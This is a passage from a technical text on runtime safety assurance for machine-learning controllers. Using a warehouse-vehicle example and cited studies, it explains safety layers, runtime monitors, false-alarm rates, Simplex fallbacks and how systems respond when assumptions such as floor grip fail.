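The theorem does not show that a sufficiently accurate layer exists. Wan and colleagues derive a limit for layers with incomplete information. Suppose an action is safe in situation x but unsafe in situation x′. The layer permits it in x with probability at least 1 − β, and in x′ the permitted set contains an unsafe action with probability at most ᾱ. Let δ measure how well the layer's readings separate the two situations, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

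ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the readings are identical, the layer has to permit the action equally often in both situations.

For example, suppose the warehouse vehicle is 3.2 m from a pallet and moving at 3 m/s. Driving on for another tenth of a second is safe on a dry floor but not on a wet one, where the vehicle would end up 2.9 m away and need 3.15 m to stop. The laser scanner provides no information about water, so δ is 0. If the layer lets the vehicle drive on in 95% of dry cases, it also does so in at least 95% of wet ones. With a moisture sensor that raises δ to 0.6, it still does so in at least 35% of wet cases. For the layer to permit the action in 95% of dry cases and at most 5% of wet ones, δ must be at least 0.9.

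More readings of the same kind do not help if they contain no information about the floor. A short burst of hard braking would help, because the vehicle slows differently on the two floors.

The limit applies to layers that try to determine during operation whether the floor is wet or dry, and a team can avoid having to do so. It can keep the floor dry, or it can permit only actions that are safe on both wet and dry floors, which for this vehicle means braking at about 3.4 m. If no action is safe on both, the layer has to call the fallback while braking still works on either floor.

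Filters that work from camera images face the same problem. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a safe and an unsafe situation can produce the same list. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a filter calibrated to accept few failures then refuses both. Of the three designs the paper compared, the one with a separate safety encoder had the least overlap between safe and unsafe situations, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

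### Shared perception

Many layers do not meet these conditions because they depend on the same perception as the controller. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes that Simplex designs and similar layers for learning agents assume that the monitor observes the true state. If the warehouse layer took its distances from the network's image processing, the silver film could cause the same error in both the layer and the network.

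Suppose the network and the safety layer each miss 1 in 1,000 obstacles. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. If the layer misses half of the obstacles that the network misses, both fail once in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. The layer's overall miss rate can still be 1 in 1,000, so testing the layer alone would not reveal the problem. *Physical AI* therefore calls for testing safeguards together as well as individually.

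Using different software does not guarantee independent errors. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites experiments in which independently developed versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The risk of shared errors is even greater when a single learned model both chooses actions and evaluates them. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared data and internal representations can make several functions fail together.

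*Perception Simplex* (2022) gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector, which uses conventional algorithms with known limits. The layer overrides the learned system when that system misses a safety-critical obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* points out two drawbacks of this design. The layer checks only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and its only response is a full stop.

### A learned model inside the layer

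Some hazards, such as a stack of blocks toppling, are hard to describe with a formula. Engineers can build a safety filter for them around a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The filter then has its own range of training data, and its safety guarantee can fail outside that range.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car entered a dangerous region that was missing from the world model's training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time with no filter and 30% with a filter based on a world model. A version that also avoided actions with highly uncertain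 outcomes reduced failures to 20%, but left 8% of the tasks unfinished instead of 1%.

This approach works only if the model's uncertainty rises when its predictions are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a case much like the wet floor, in which a car crossed a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The uncertainty score used by Seo and colleagues stayed low there, and the existing filters let the car collide. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows next. The prediction error rose in the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time. Their statistical guarantee only limits how often the error exceeds the filter's allowance, and it assumes new trips resemble the calibration trips.

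### Starting outside the safe set

A safety layer's guarantee also depends on the machine's initial state. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes this dependence in a safety argument for a neural network that controls an aircraft through a filter. The filter can keep its constraints satisfied from one step to the next, but someone still has to show that the initial state satisfies them.

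For the warehouse vehicle, this means every obstacle must come into view at least 2.3 m ahead. Suppose the old controller took corners wide and slowly, but the learned one cuts them at full speed. A pallet behind the end of a shelf then comes into view only 1.5 m ahead. The vehicle covers 0.9 m before the brakes engage and hits the pallet at about 2 m/s, even on a dry floor with good brakes. The guarantee depended on how the old controller took corners, but nobody had recorded this. In Wan and colleagues' terms, the layer permitted an unsafe action when it let the vehicle take the corner so fast.

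Rowanhill and colleagues also list the evidence that the filter itself needs, including models of the vehicle's motion, limits on outside disturbances and documented delays. Their argument covers only hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. A braking layer does not prevent a load from sliding off in a sharp turn, so the controller still needs its own evidence for that hazard.

### When a better controller makes the vehicle less safe

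A safety layer's coverage is the share of dangerous situations it resolves, and retraining the controller can change it. A retrained controller that causes fewer dangerous situations therefore does not always make the vehicle safer, because the layer may fail to resolve a larger share of them. Multiplying the rate of dangerous situations by the share the layer fails to resolve can give a misleading accident rate if the coverage was measured before retraining.

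In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested a safety layer around a driving network in a simulated city. They saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. The layer had its own laser sensor and conventional code, so it did not share the network's perception. The researchers recorded each trip without the layer, then replayed it and let the layer brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

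In default traffic, coverage fell from 76% with the first version of the network to 57% with the last. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the layer | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the layer prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the layer | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later network crashed 26% less often than the earlier one without the layer, but 18% more often with it. It had learned to handle many situations that the layer could also handle, and a larger share of the situations it still could not handle were too hard for the layer. Averaged over all four traffic settings, the later network crashed 0.174 times per km with the layer. A prediction that reused the coverage measured with version 2 would have been 0.107, or 39% too low.

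The simulated car crashed far more often than any real product would, and in this setup the safety layer could not cause accidents by braking needlessly. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is.

The experiment is compatible with Wan and colleagues' theorem because nobody had proved that this layer would prevent every crash, and its coverage was an average over the situations that a particular network produced. Retraining the network may change that average, but it does not affect a limit proved for the worst possible controller. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the network and the layer together after every change to the network.

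### More demands, more failures

A learned controller that leaves its data range can also suddenly raise the demand rate. Suppose a layer fails once in 1,000 demands, perhaps because the brakes sometimes stick. At a quiet site, a well-trained network triggers the layer once per 1,000 hours, so it fails once per million hours on average. When the silver pallets arrive, the network triggers the layer every hour, and the average rises to one failure per 1,000 hours.

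For 20 vehicles that each run 16 hours a day, this is the difference between one failure in almost nine years and one every three days. Even occasional operation outside the data range can cause most of the failures. If the vehicles meet silver pallets during only 1% of their working time, the layer fails about once per 91,000 hours, and 91% of the failures occur during that 1%.

The wet floor changes the chance of failure per demand instead. If the vehicles always travel at 3 m/s and obstacles appear at the braking distance, every demand on a wet floor ends in a collision. The four combinations then give these average failure rates:

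| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pallets | 1 per million hours | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Silver pallets | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per hour |

With these numbers, silver pallets on a dry floor are as dangerous as familiar pallets on a wet one, but they produce very different event logs. The silver pallets cause about 1,000 interventions for each failure, so the team has plenty of warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists frequent activation of a safety filter among the signs that safety margins may be shrinking, even when no single event is a failure. On the wet floor, the demand rate stays normal and the first intervention ends in a collision. A falling demand rate can also mislead, since the remaining demands may be the ones the layer handles worst.

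The demand rate also matters for Wan and colleagues' bound. η has to cover a controller that triggers the fallback as often as it can, although they write that the controller affects only performance and never the bound. A fallback that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 demands. To keep that chance below 1%, it may fail only about once in 100,000 demands.

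Frequent full braking also wears the tyres, so a high demand rate can eventually make the 4 m/s² assumption false. The warehouse team should give the demand rate its own entry in the register and record which version of the network produced the figure.

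## How can a system tell that it has left its envelope?

On the wet floor, the warehouse vehicle's demand rate stays normal until the first collision, so the team needs another way to notice that the braking assumption has failed. Engineers use three kinds of runtime monitor to check for signs of such a failure during operation. A condition monitor compares measured conditions, such as speed or altitude, with the limits in the written ODD. A motion monitor compares the machine's actual motion with the model's prediction. A data monitor compares the learned component's inputs or internal signals with those from its training.

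### Measured conditions and written limits

A condition monitor checks whether each sensor reading is within its permitted range. The rules are short and explicit, so engineers can verify them the way they verify ordinary software. The monitor can also warn before anything goes wrong, for example when a vehicle approaches the edge of its permitted area.

A monitor needs a sensor for every condition in the written envelope, and it cannot detect conditions the envelope omits, such as a wet floor. A moisture sensor under the vehicle would raise an alarm only once the vehicle had reached the water. Sensors in the floor by the dock door would warn earlier, but only about water in that spot. The monitor also cannot check whether a limit is right, so it will raise no alarm about a damp floor if the envelope wrongly permits one.

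In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested a condition monitor in flight at the German Aerospace Center. As in the earlier example, the drone's neural network looked for people on a landing pad, and the envelope covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and angles within 10 degrees of level. Mannequins stood in for people, and virtual fences marked the permitted area. On some of the twelve flights, the researchers deliberately left the envelope by flying at 10 m and 80 m, at 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

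The researchers recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random 587 by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. When they excluded the images from outside the envelope, these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

The network clearly worked better inside the envelope. But most of the flights outside it were far outside, so the test gives little evidence on whether 50 m is a better limit than 60 m. Even inside the envelope, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and a condition monitor cannot flag those misses. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot.

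### Observed and predicted motion

Suppose the warehouse vehicle measures its speed every 50 ms. During full braking, the model predicts that the speed falls by at least 0.2 m/s between readings. On the wet floor it falls by only 0.1 m/s, so a motion monitor can raise an alarm. This works without a moisture sensor, even if nobody anticipated water. Oil, worn tyres and an overloaded vehicle also make the speed fall by less than predicted.

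ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer published in 2014, is the formal version of this idea. Engineers first prove that a mathematical model of the machine is safe. ModelPlex then derives from that model a formula about two successive measurements, together with a proof that the formula is correct. If the formula is true, the model permits the change that the sensors recorded, and the safety proof covers that step. If it is false, the machine has done something the model rules out, and the fallback can take over. For full braking in the warehouse, with speeds v before and v⁺ after a time Δt, the formula would include

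v⁺ ≤ max(0, v − 4Δt).

Real measurements contain noise, so the model needs to allow for it. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical alternative. Its motion monitor tests whether any of the parameter values that the model permits could have produced the last few observations.

Like the braking log, a motion monitor provides no evidence about the brakes while the vehicle drives steadily or stops gently. The first clear evidence comes when the safety layer brakes fully, 1.4 m from an obstacle. One reading later, the vehicle is travelling at 2.9 m/s and needs 2.1 m to stop, but only 1.25 m is left, so the monitor raises a correct alarm too late to prevent a collision.

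A deliberate test can provide the evidence earlier. If the vehicle brakes fully for 0.2 s as it enters each aisle, it loses at least 0.8 m/s on a dry floor and 0.4 m/s on a wet one. With speed readings accurate to 0.05 m/s, the two results cannot overlap. The test covers only the stretch of floor where the vehicle braked, so a puddle at the far end of the aisle can still cause a collision.

A motion monitor is no help with the silver pallets from the previous section. The vehicle drives towards them exactly as the model predicts.

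### Inputs and training data

Data monitors look for signs that the learned component is receiving unfamiliar input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two groups. Out-of-distribution monitors examine the input before the network processes it. Out-of-model-scope monitors examine the network's internal signals or output for signs of a mistake. The two can give different results because a network may process an unfamiliar image correctly or make a mistake on a familiar one.

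The German drone also had an input monitor. It computed four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. On the last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Altitude, speed and angle were within limits, so the condition monitor found no violation. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge share stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it. Any threshold between these values would have separated the blurred images from the rest. The researchers made this comparison after the flight and tried only one kind of blur.

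Checking each property separately leaves the same gap as an envelope made of separate ranges. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average and accounts for how the properties vary together.

On the wet floor, a data monitor gives a warning only if the water makes the images look different from the training images, and a thin film may not. If the team adds pictures of wet floors to the training data so that the network steers well there, the monitor correctly treats a wet floor as familiar and gives no warning, even though the vehicle still cannot stop in time.

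### A comparison on runway images

Dario and colleagues distinguish three approaches, none of which is a motion monitor, and tried all three on the task of finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The condition monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against an approach cone, with limits such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle within 10 degrees. The input monitor used the same four image properties as the drone and flagged extreme values. The internal monitor recorded the signals in the network's last layer during correct detections, enclosed them in boxes, and flagged any later signal outside the boxes.

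The public training data did not match the written envelope well. Only 64% of the 12,212 images lay inside the approach cone, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen, and it made an error on 20.2% of the images. The percentages below are calculated from the rates the researchers report.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were errors |
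|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Inputs | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Only the internal monitor clearly beat chance on this test. A program that rejected images at random would be right in 20% of its rejections, and the condition and input monitors did little better.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the gains from each nearly add up when all three run together. But the gains from random rejections would nearly add up too. Three independent monitors that caught 23%, 20% and 20% of errors by chance would together catch 51%. The condition monitor, though, is meant to enforce the written limits, even where the network works beyond them.

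A second experiment showed clearer differences between the monitors. The researchers added blur, fog, brightness or noise to the test images at three strengths but left the position data unchanged, so the condition monitor could not detect the damage. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, but the internal monitor caught only 6% of the errors because it depended on signals from the network, which the noise had disturbed.

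With the mildest noise, the input monitor rejected almost every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. With a medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Taxiing along a runway

NASA researchers used a simulator to find where a learned component fails, then turned the results into monitoring rules. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes their study of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A statistical program chose starting positions, times of day and faults for the simulated runs, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure.

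The training images were all from 9 a.m. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) turns this into a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The paper reports that performance drops after 2 p.m., so the rule seems to permit half an hour of reduced performance. Time of day is a proxy for light, which also varies with season and weather, so the monitor checks the brightness and sharpness of the image as well.

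The simulations also showed that dirt on the lens matters much more near the horizon and near the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centreline. The monitor finds blocked areas in the image and compares them with a map of these risky places, so it doesn't raise an alarm for every harmless speck. A second network did worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor can switch to it when a speck falls in a risky place. Each map applies only to one trained network, so engineers would have to redo the analysis after retraining.

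Other rules apply to the network's output estimates, which should not freeze, jump wildly or make the aircraft weave from side to side. These rules catch some errors without any record of the training data.

All of these results come from a simulator, and He and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for the complete set of rules. They mention a wet runway as a condition they could add, but they did not test it. The camera might detect a change in the surface, but none of the rules compares the aircraft's braking with a prediction.

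### Combining monitors into one confidence value

Ruchkin and colleagues propose a three-step method for combining the results of several monitors. Engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula specifying which assumptions must hold for the guarantee to apply. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds. Finally, they combine these probabilities according to the formula. If two assumptions must both hold and their monitors output 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is the product, 0.72.

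The formula can depend on the situation. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, an earlier position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes an underwater vehicle that avoids obstacles while following a pipeline. The assumption that the vehicle misses no obstacles matters while it detects none, but the accuracy of its obstacle distance measurements matters only once it detects one. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions keeps the combined confidence from being needlessly low.

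Each monitor also has to be calibrated, which means that when it outputs 0.8, its assumption holds about 80% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues adjust each monitor on a separate set of recorded runs. For the product of two outputs M₁ and M₂, they then prove a limit on the average error of the combined value, under these conditions:

- Among moments with the same combined value, whether one assumption holds gives no information about the other.
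- Once a monitor's own output is known, the combined value adds no information about its assumption.
- The outputs of each monitor vary no more among moments with the same combined value than they do overall.

If the monitors' largest calibration errors are e₁ and e₂, the average error is at most

max[4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂].

With calibration errors of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for each output, the limit is about 0.14.

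The first condition often fails in practice. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues warn that assumptions about one component are almost always correlated. For example, a murky sonar image can cause both a missed obstacle and a wrong distance. They recommend monitoring such assumptions together.

The harm from wrongly assuming independence depends on the formula. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9. If the guarantee needs both, assuming independence gives 0.81. If a shared cause makes them fail together, the true probability is 0.9, so the estimate is conservative. If they never fail together, the true probability is 0.8, so the estimate is only slightly too high. But if the guarantee needs just one of two redundant sensors, each working with probability 0.9, a shared cause that makes them fail together raises the chance of failure from 1% to 10%. This is as dangerous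 as it was for the network and the braking layer.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In one, an underpowered car had to swing back and forth to climb a hill within 110 steps. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay 10 to 50 m from a pipeline, with a one in three chance that a fin would jam. Each system had one monitor for its state and one for its motion. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives higher confidence than an unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

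| Confidence value | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors helped the car considerably but the underwater vehicle only a little. A method that learned the two monitors' joint behavior from records of both together reached 0.92 for the underwater vehicle, which suggests that the product loses useful information.

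The assumptions were closely tied to safety in both cases. When they failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%. For a machine with a larger safety margin, low confidence in the assumptions would be a weaker sign of danger. The car's combined monitor also remained overconfident at the top of the scale, even after the researchers tuned it to be cautious. They suggest using such values as an early warning, not as the final judgement on safety.

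### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 camera frame in 1,000 is outside the envelope. A monitor detects 95% of these frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 frames, 100 are outside and cause 95 alarms. The other 99,900 cause 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

95/(95 + 999) = 8.7%.

At ten frames per second, the vehicle produces an alarm about every nine seconds, and more than nine in ten are false. Better detection would hardly change this, since even with perfect detection only 9.1% of alarms would be correct. Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more, but it has to fall to about 1 in 1,000 frames before half of the alarms are correct.

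Silence is more informative. Only 5 of the 98,906 frames without an alarm are outside the envelope, or about 1 in 20,000.

Test results can understate the share of a monitor's rejections that are false alarms, because researchers usually include many failures in their tests. In the landing experiment, the network failed on one image in five, and 38% of the internal monitor's rejections were correct. If the network failed on 1 image in 1,000, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 1 rejection in 400 would be correct.

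### Waiting for more evidence

If the vehicle usually stays outside its envelope for many frames at a time, the monitor can wait for a second alarm. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the vehicle is outside by 0.95/0.01 = 95. The odds start at 1 to 999, so one alarm gives a probability of 8.7%, two in a row give 90%, and three give 99.9%. False alarms also become rarer. At ten frames per second, two in a row occur about every 17 minutes, and three about every 28 hours.

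This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but they rarely are. A reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If a false alarm is followed by another 90% of the time, two alarms in a row are correct only about 9% of the time, so waiting for the second alarm gains almost nothing. The monitor should therefore combine evidence that can fail separately, such as frames from different positions or readings from a different sensor.

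The vehicle also keeps moving while the system waits for more frames. At 3 m/s, it travels 0.3 m before the second frame and 0.6 m before the third, both more than the braking layer's 0.27 m margin.

The NASA monitor uses longer delays. To avoid too many false alarms, He and Schumann let it ignore short lapses. An example rule in the earlier study tolerates an out-of-range heading for up to two seconds. Another rule raises an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts over ten seconds. At the maximum permitted taxi speed of 5 m/s, the aircraft could roll 50 m in that time and drift almost 9 m sideways. Much of the researchers' analysis used a limit of 40 feet, or about 12 m, from the centreline, so an aircraft that started 4 m off the centreline could cross that limit before the alarm.

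How long to gather evidence before acting depends on how quickly a false assumption can cause harm. Tyres wear over weeks, so the team can average measurements from hundreds of stops before it acts. A wet patch can cause a collision on the next trip, so there is time for perhaps one braking test.

### The monitor's own envelope

Monitors also depend on assumptions, so each one might seem to need another monitor to check it, and so on without end. Ruchkin and colleagues raise a version of this objection against advanced safety monitors, which rely on the same models of motion and perception that engineers want to check. Even the simple altitude check on the German drone had its own envelope. It subtracted the ground height on a stored map from the satellite altitude, so an error in the map would have produced an equal error in the calculated height.

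Statistical calibration has the same problem. Conformal prediction, a common method, sets an alarm threshold from recorded scores, much as the kernel method did for its envelope. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 999 normal scores, a new normal input has at most a 1% chance of scoring above it. The proof requires the new data to resemble the calibration data, in the sense that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely.

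Leaving the envelope usually breaks that condition. The 1% therefore limits false alarms only in familiar surroundings, and it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor will detect. New lamps in the warehouse could also push the false-alarm rate to 5%. The team can notice this by counting alarms. It should expect about 10 among 1,000 frames from separate trips, so 50 would be a clear sign that the calibration is out of date.

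The best reply to the objection is that the chain of monitors can end at a check whose few assumptions are easy to test. For example, the braking check in the register needs a working accelerometer, a clock and a level floor. On a ramp that slopes down at 5 degrees, gravity makes the accelerometer read about 0.9 m/s² too high. The vehicle could slow at 3.1 m/s² while the log shows 4 m/s², and that is slightly below the lowest deceleration the 27 cm margin can cover. But the same error appears when the vehicle stands still on the ramp and the reading should be zero, so a technician can find it in a minute without a model of the network or a set of training images.

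Such a check also fails for different reasons than the network does. Dirt on the lens, silver film and unfamiliar lighting do not affect an accelerometer. The landing experiment gives this some support, since the monitor inside the network failed under strong noise but the four simple image measurements did not. Most of those measurements did not detect the frosted blur, however, so a simple check can still miss a great deal.

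Physical checks also cover only physical assumptions. An accelerometer cannot show whether the network will recognise a silver pallet. To cover that assumption, the team has to rely on a data monitor, which gives a weaker guarantee, or on a laser scanner that measures the distance without the network.

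## What should happen when an assumption fails?

Suppose the braking check shows that the warehouse vehicles slow at only 2 m/s² near the loading dock. The team first has to make the vehicles safe on the floor as it is, preferably within minutes. It then has to repair the guarantee, which can take weeks.

### Limiting the operation

The quickest response is a lower speed limit. The layer still brakes at 2.3 m, so the vehicle stops in time only if

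0.3v + v²/(2 × 2) ≤ 2.3,

which lowers the safe speed from 3 m/s to just under 2.5 m/s. That leaves no margin. To keep the original 27 cm, the limit has to be 2.3 m/s, and each trip then takes 30% longer. At 2 m/s, the vehicle could stop even if the deceleration fell to 1.2 m/s², which is useful when nobody yet knows how slippery the floor is.

The team could instead widen the margin by braking at 3.4 m, or restrict the permitted conditions by closing the wet aisles. It could also hand the vehicles over to human drivers, who can steer around puddles, although the wet floor would still limit their braking. Stopping the whole fleet makes sense when the team does not know how large the problem is, provided the parked vehicles do not block an exit.

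Any limit needs time to take effect. A vehicle moving at 3 m/s on the wet floor covers 0.9 m before its brakes engage and another 0.9 m while it slows to 2.3 m/s. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after release, therefore states that restrictions must act before recovery becomes impossible.

Slowing down may also be the wrong response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo changed the permitted conditions the same day. It used weather-related controls and new map data to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. On 6 May, it was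 still developing the final remedy.

The interim limit had its own weakness, because a limit based on forecasts still relies on the assumption that some warning will come before the flooding. Claims Journal (2026) reports that another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta in May, before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that such alerts are only one of its inputs. Waymo can also suspend service, as it did in the San Francisco Bay Area in November during heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

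### When the fallback needs the same assumption

The warehouse layer responds to danger by braking fully, but the wet floor has weakened its braking. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a small rover with the same kind of fallback. The fallback brakes at the rover's maximum deceleration, and the layer uses an assumed value for that deceleration to decide when the fallback must take over. If the true deceleration is half the assumed one, the rover needs twice the distance the layer has left for it to stop.

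Other fallbacks have the same problem. A passenger in Atlanta told AJC that her Waymo taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park. Pulling over helps only if the car can drive on the ground beside the road, and a storm that floods the road can flood that ground too. Zhou and colleagues point out that going back to an older version of the software cannot undo a mechanical fault or a change in friction.

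Engineers can find many of these cases by naming a response to the failure of each assumption in the register and checking whether that response needs the same assumption. An emergency stop from 3 m/s fails this test, but the lower speed limit passes because a vehicle on an empty stretch can slow gently to 2.3 m/s with very little grip.

### Checking the backup plan during operation

In the original Simplex design, engineers must prove before release that the fallback controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check during operation. The design treats both controllers as black boxes, and either may be wrong. At each step:

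1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands, so that together they form a plan with a safe ending, such as a standstill.
3. A decision module uses a model of the machine to predict the result. If the machine would stay safe throughout the plan, and afterwards while it repeats the last command forever, the module stores the new plan. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
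4. The machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If the machine starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans, the machine has a safe plan at every step. This argument does not depend on how the two controllers behave. If a check takes too long, the module abandons it and the machine follows the stored plan.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle is 2.5 m from a pallet and moves at 3 m/s. The network proposes to drive on for 0.1 s, and the backup controller adds full braking after that. Braking would begin 2.2 m from the pallet, and the vehicle needs 2.03 m to stop, so the module accepts the plan. At the next step, the same proposal would delay braking until 1.9 m, so the module rejects it. The vehicle follows the stored plan instead and stops about 17 cm from the pallet.

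In one case study, neural networks steered a group of 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. When the networks had direct control, two of the aircraft collided. With a safety check in place, all 15 crossed and kept 1,500 feet apart.

The check catches a faulty backup plan, such as one that swerves into a shelf, but not a wrong model. If the module assumes 4 m/s² on a floor that allows only 2 m/s², it accepts the same plan at 2.5 m and the vehicle hits the pallet at about 1.9 m/s. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the design needs an accurate model, but they do not consider this a great burden because conventional control theory needs one too. When an assumption fails, however, the design no longer has an accurate model.

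The design makes a correction easier. Once the team enters 2 m/s², the module uses the new value at its next check, and nobody has to prove anything new about the backup controller. But the stored plan passed its check under the old value. At 3 m/s, the correction has to arrive while at least 3.15 m of floor is clear. If it arrives when the vehicle is 2.5 m from the pallet, no safe plan remains.

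The team can avoid this race by assuming a range of decelerations. The formal definition requires a plan to be safe under every disturbance that the model allows, so the module could accept only plans that let the vehicle stop safely at any deceleration between 2 and 4 m/s². The vehicle would then start braking much earlier everywhere, including on dry floors.

### Layers that revise their own model

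A layer can limit this caution to the places that need it by learning from its own measurements. In the method from *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), the layer measures how the machine moves and subtracts the motion its model predicted. The difference is the disturbance, which includes wind, slippery ground and errors in the model.

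A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a quantity between scattered measurements, then gives every state x an expected disturbance μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The uncertainty is larger where the machine has little experience. For each component of the disturbance, the layer takes the interval

μ(x) − zσ(x) to μ(x) + zσ(x).

The intervals together form a box. If the disturbance has n independent components and the box should contain the true disturbance with probability p, each interval must contain its component with probability p^(1/n). For p = 95%, z is 1.96 with one component and 2.39 with three.

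The layer then computes the safe set with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. This method assumes that the disturbance always pushes the machine towards danger as hard as the box allows, and finds the states from which the best control can still keep the machine safe.

In the warehouse, the layer might estimate a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² in the dry aisles and 2.2 m/s² near the dock, each with an uncertainty of 0.1 m/s². The lower ends of the intervals are 4.3 and 2.0 m/s². With 2.3 m of clear floor ahead, the vehicle may travel at 3.3 m/s in the aisles and just under 2.5 m/s near the dock.

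The probability p applies to one state at a time. If errors at different states were independent, a 95% bound would be correct at all 20 states in a sequence only 36% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are usually correlated, so the real probability is higher, but it is still below 95% for a whole trip.

Computing a new safe set takes time, and the old bound may fail before the new set is ready. The framework therefore keeps comparing new disturbances with the bound. Each state has a safety value, which measures how close the machine would come to a violation from there in the worst case. When observations lower confidence in the bound, the layer requires a higher safety value, which confines the machine to a smaller set. The bound then only has to hold on the edge of the smaller set, because the machine must cross that edge to leave, and the safety controller can still push it back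 there.

Fisac and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, while it learned to fly by trial and error. Their safety analysis treated the quadrotor as a point with mass, yet the quadrotor never crashed while learning. When they introduced a strong disturbance in flight, it retreated from the disturbance.

Retreating to a smaller safe set works when the disturbance is local. If water covers only the floor by the dock, the vehicle can stay in the part of its safe set where the old bound still holds. If the whole floor is wet, the bound fails on the edge of every smaller set. The extra distance may still prevent a collision, but the layer can't guarantee safety until it computes a new safe set from the lower deceleration.

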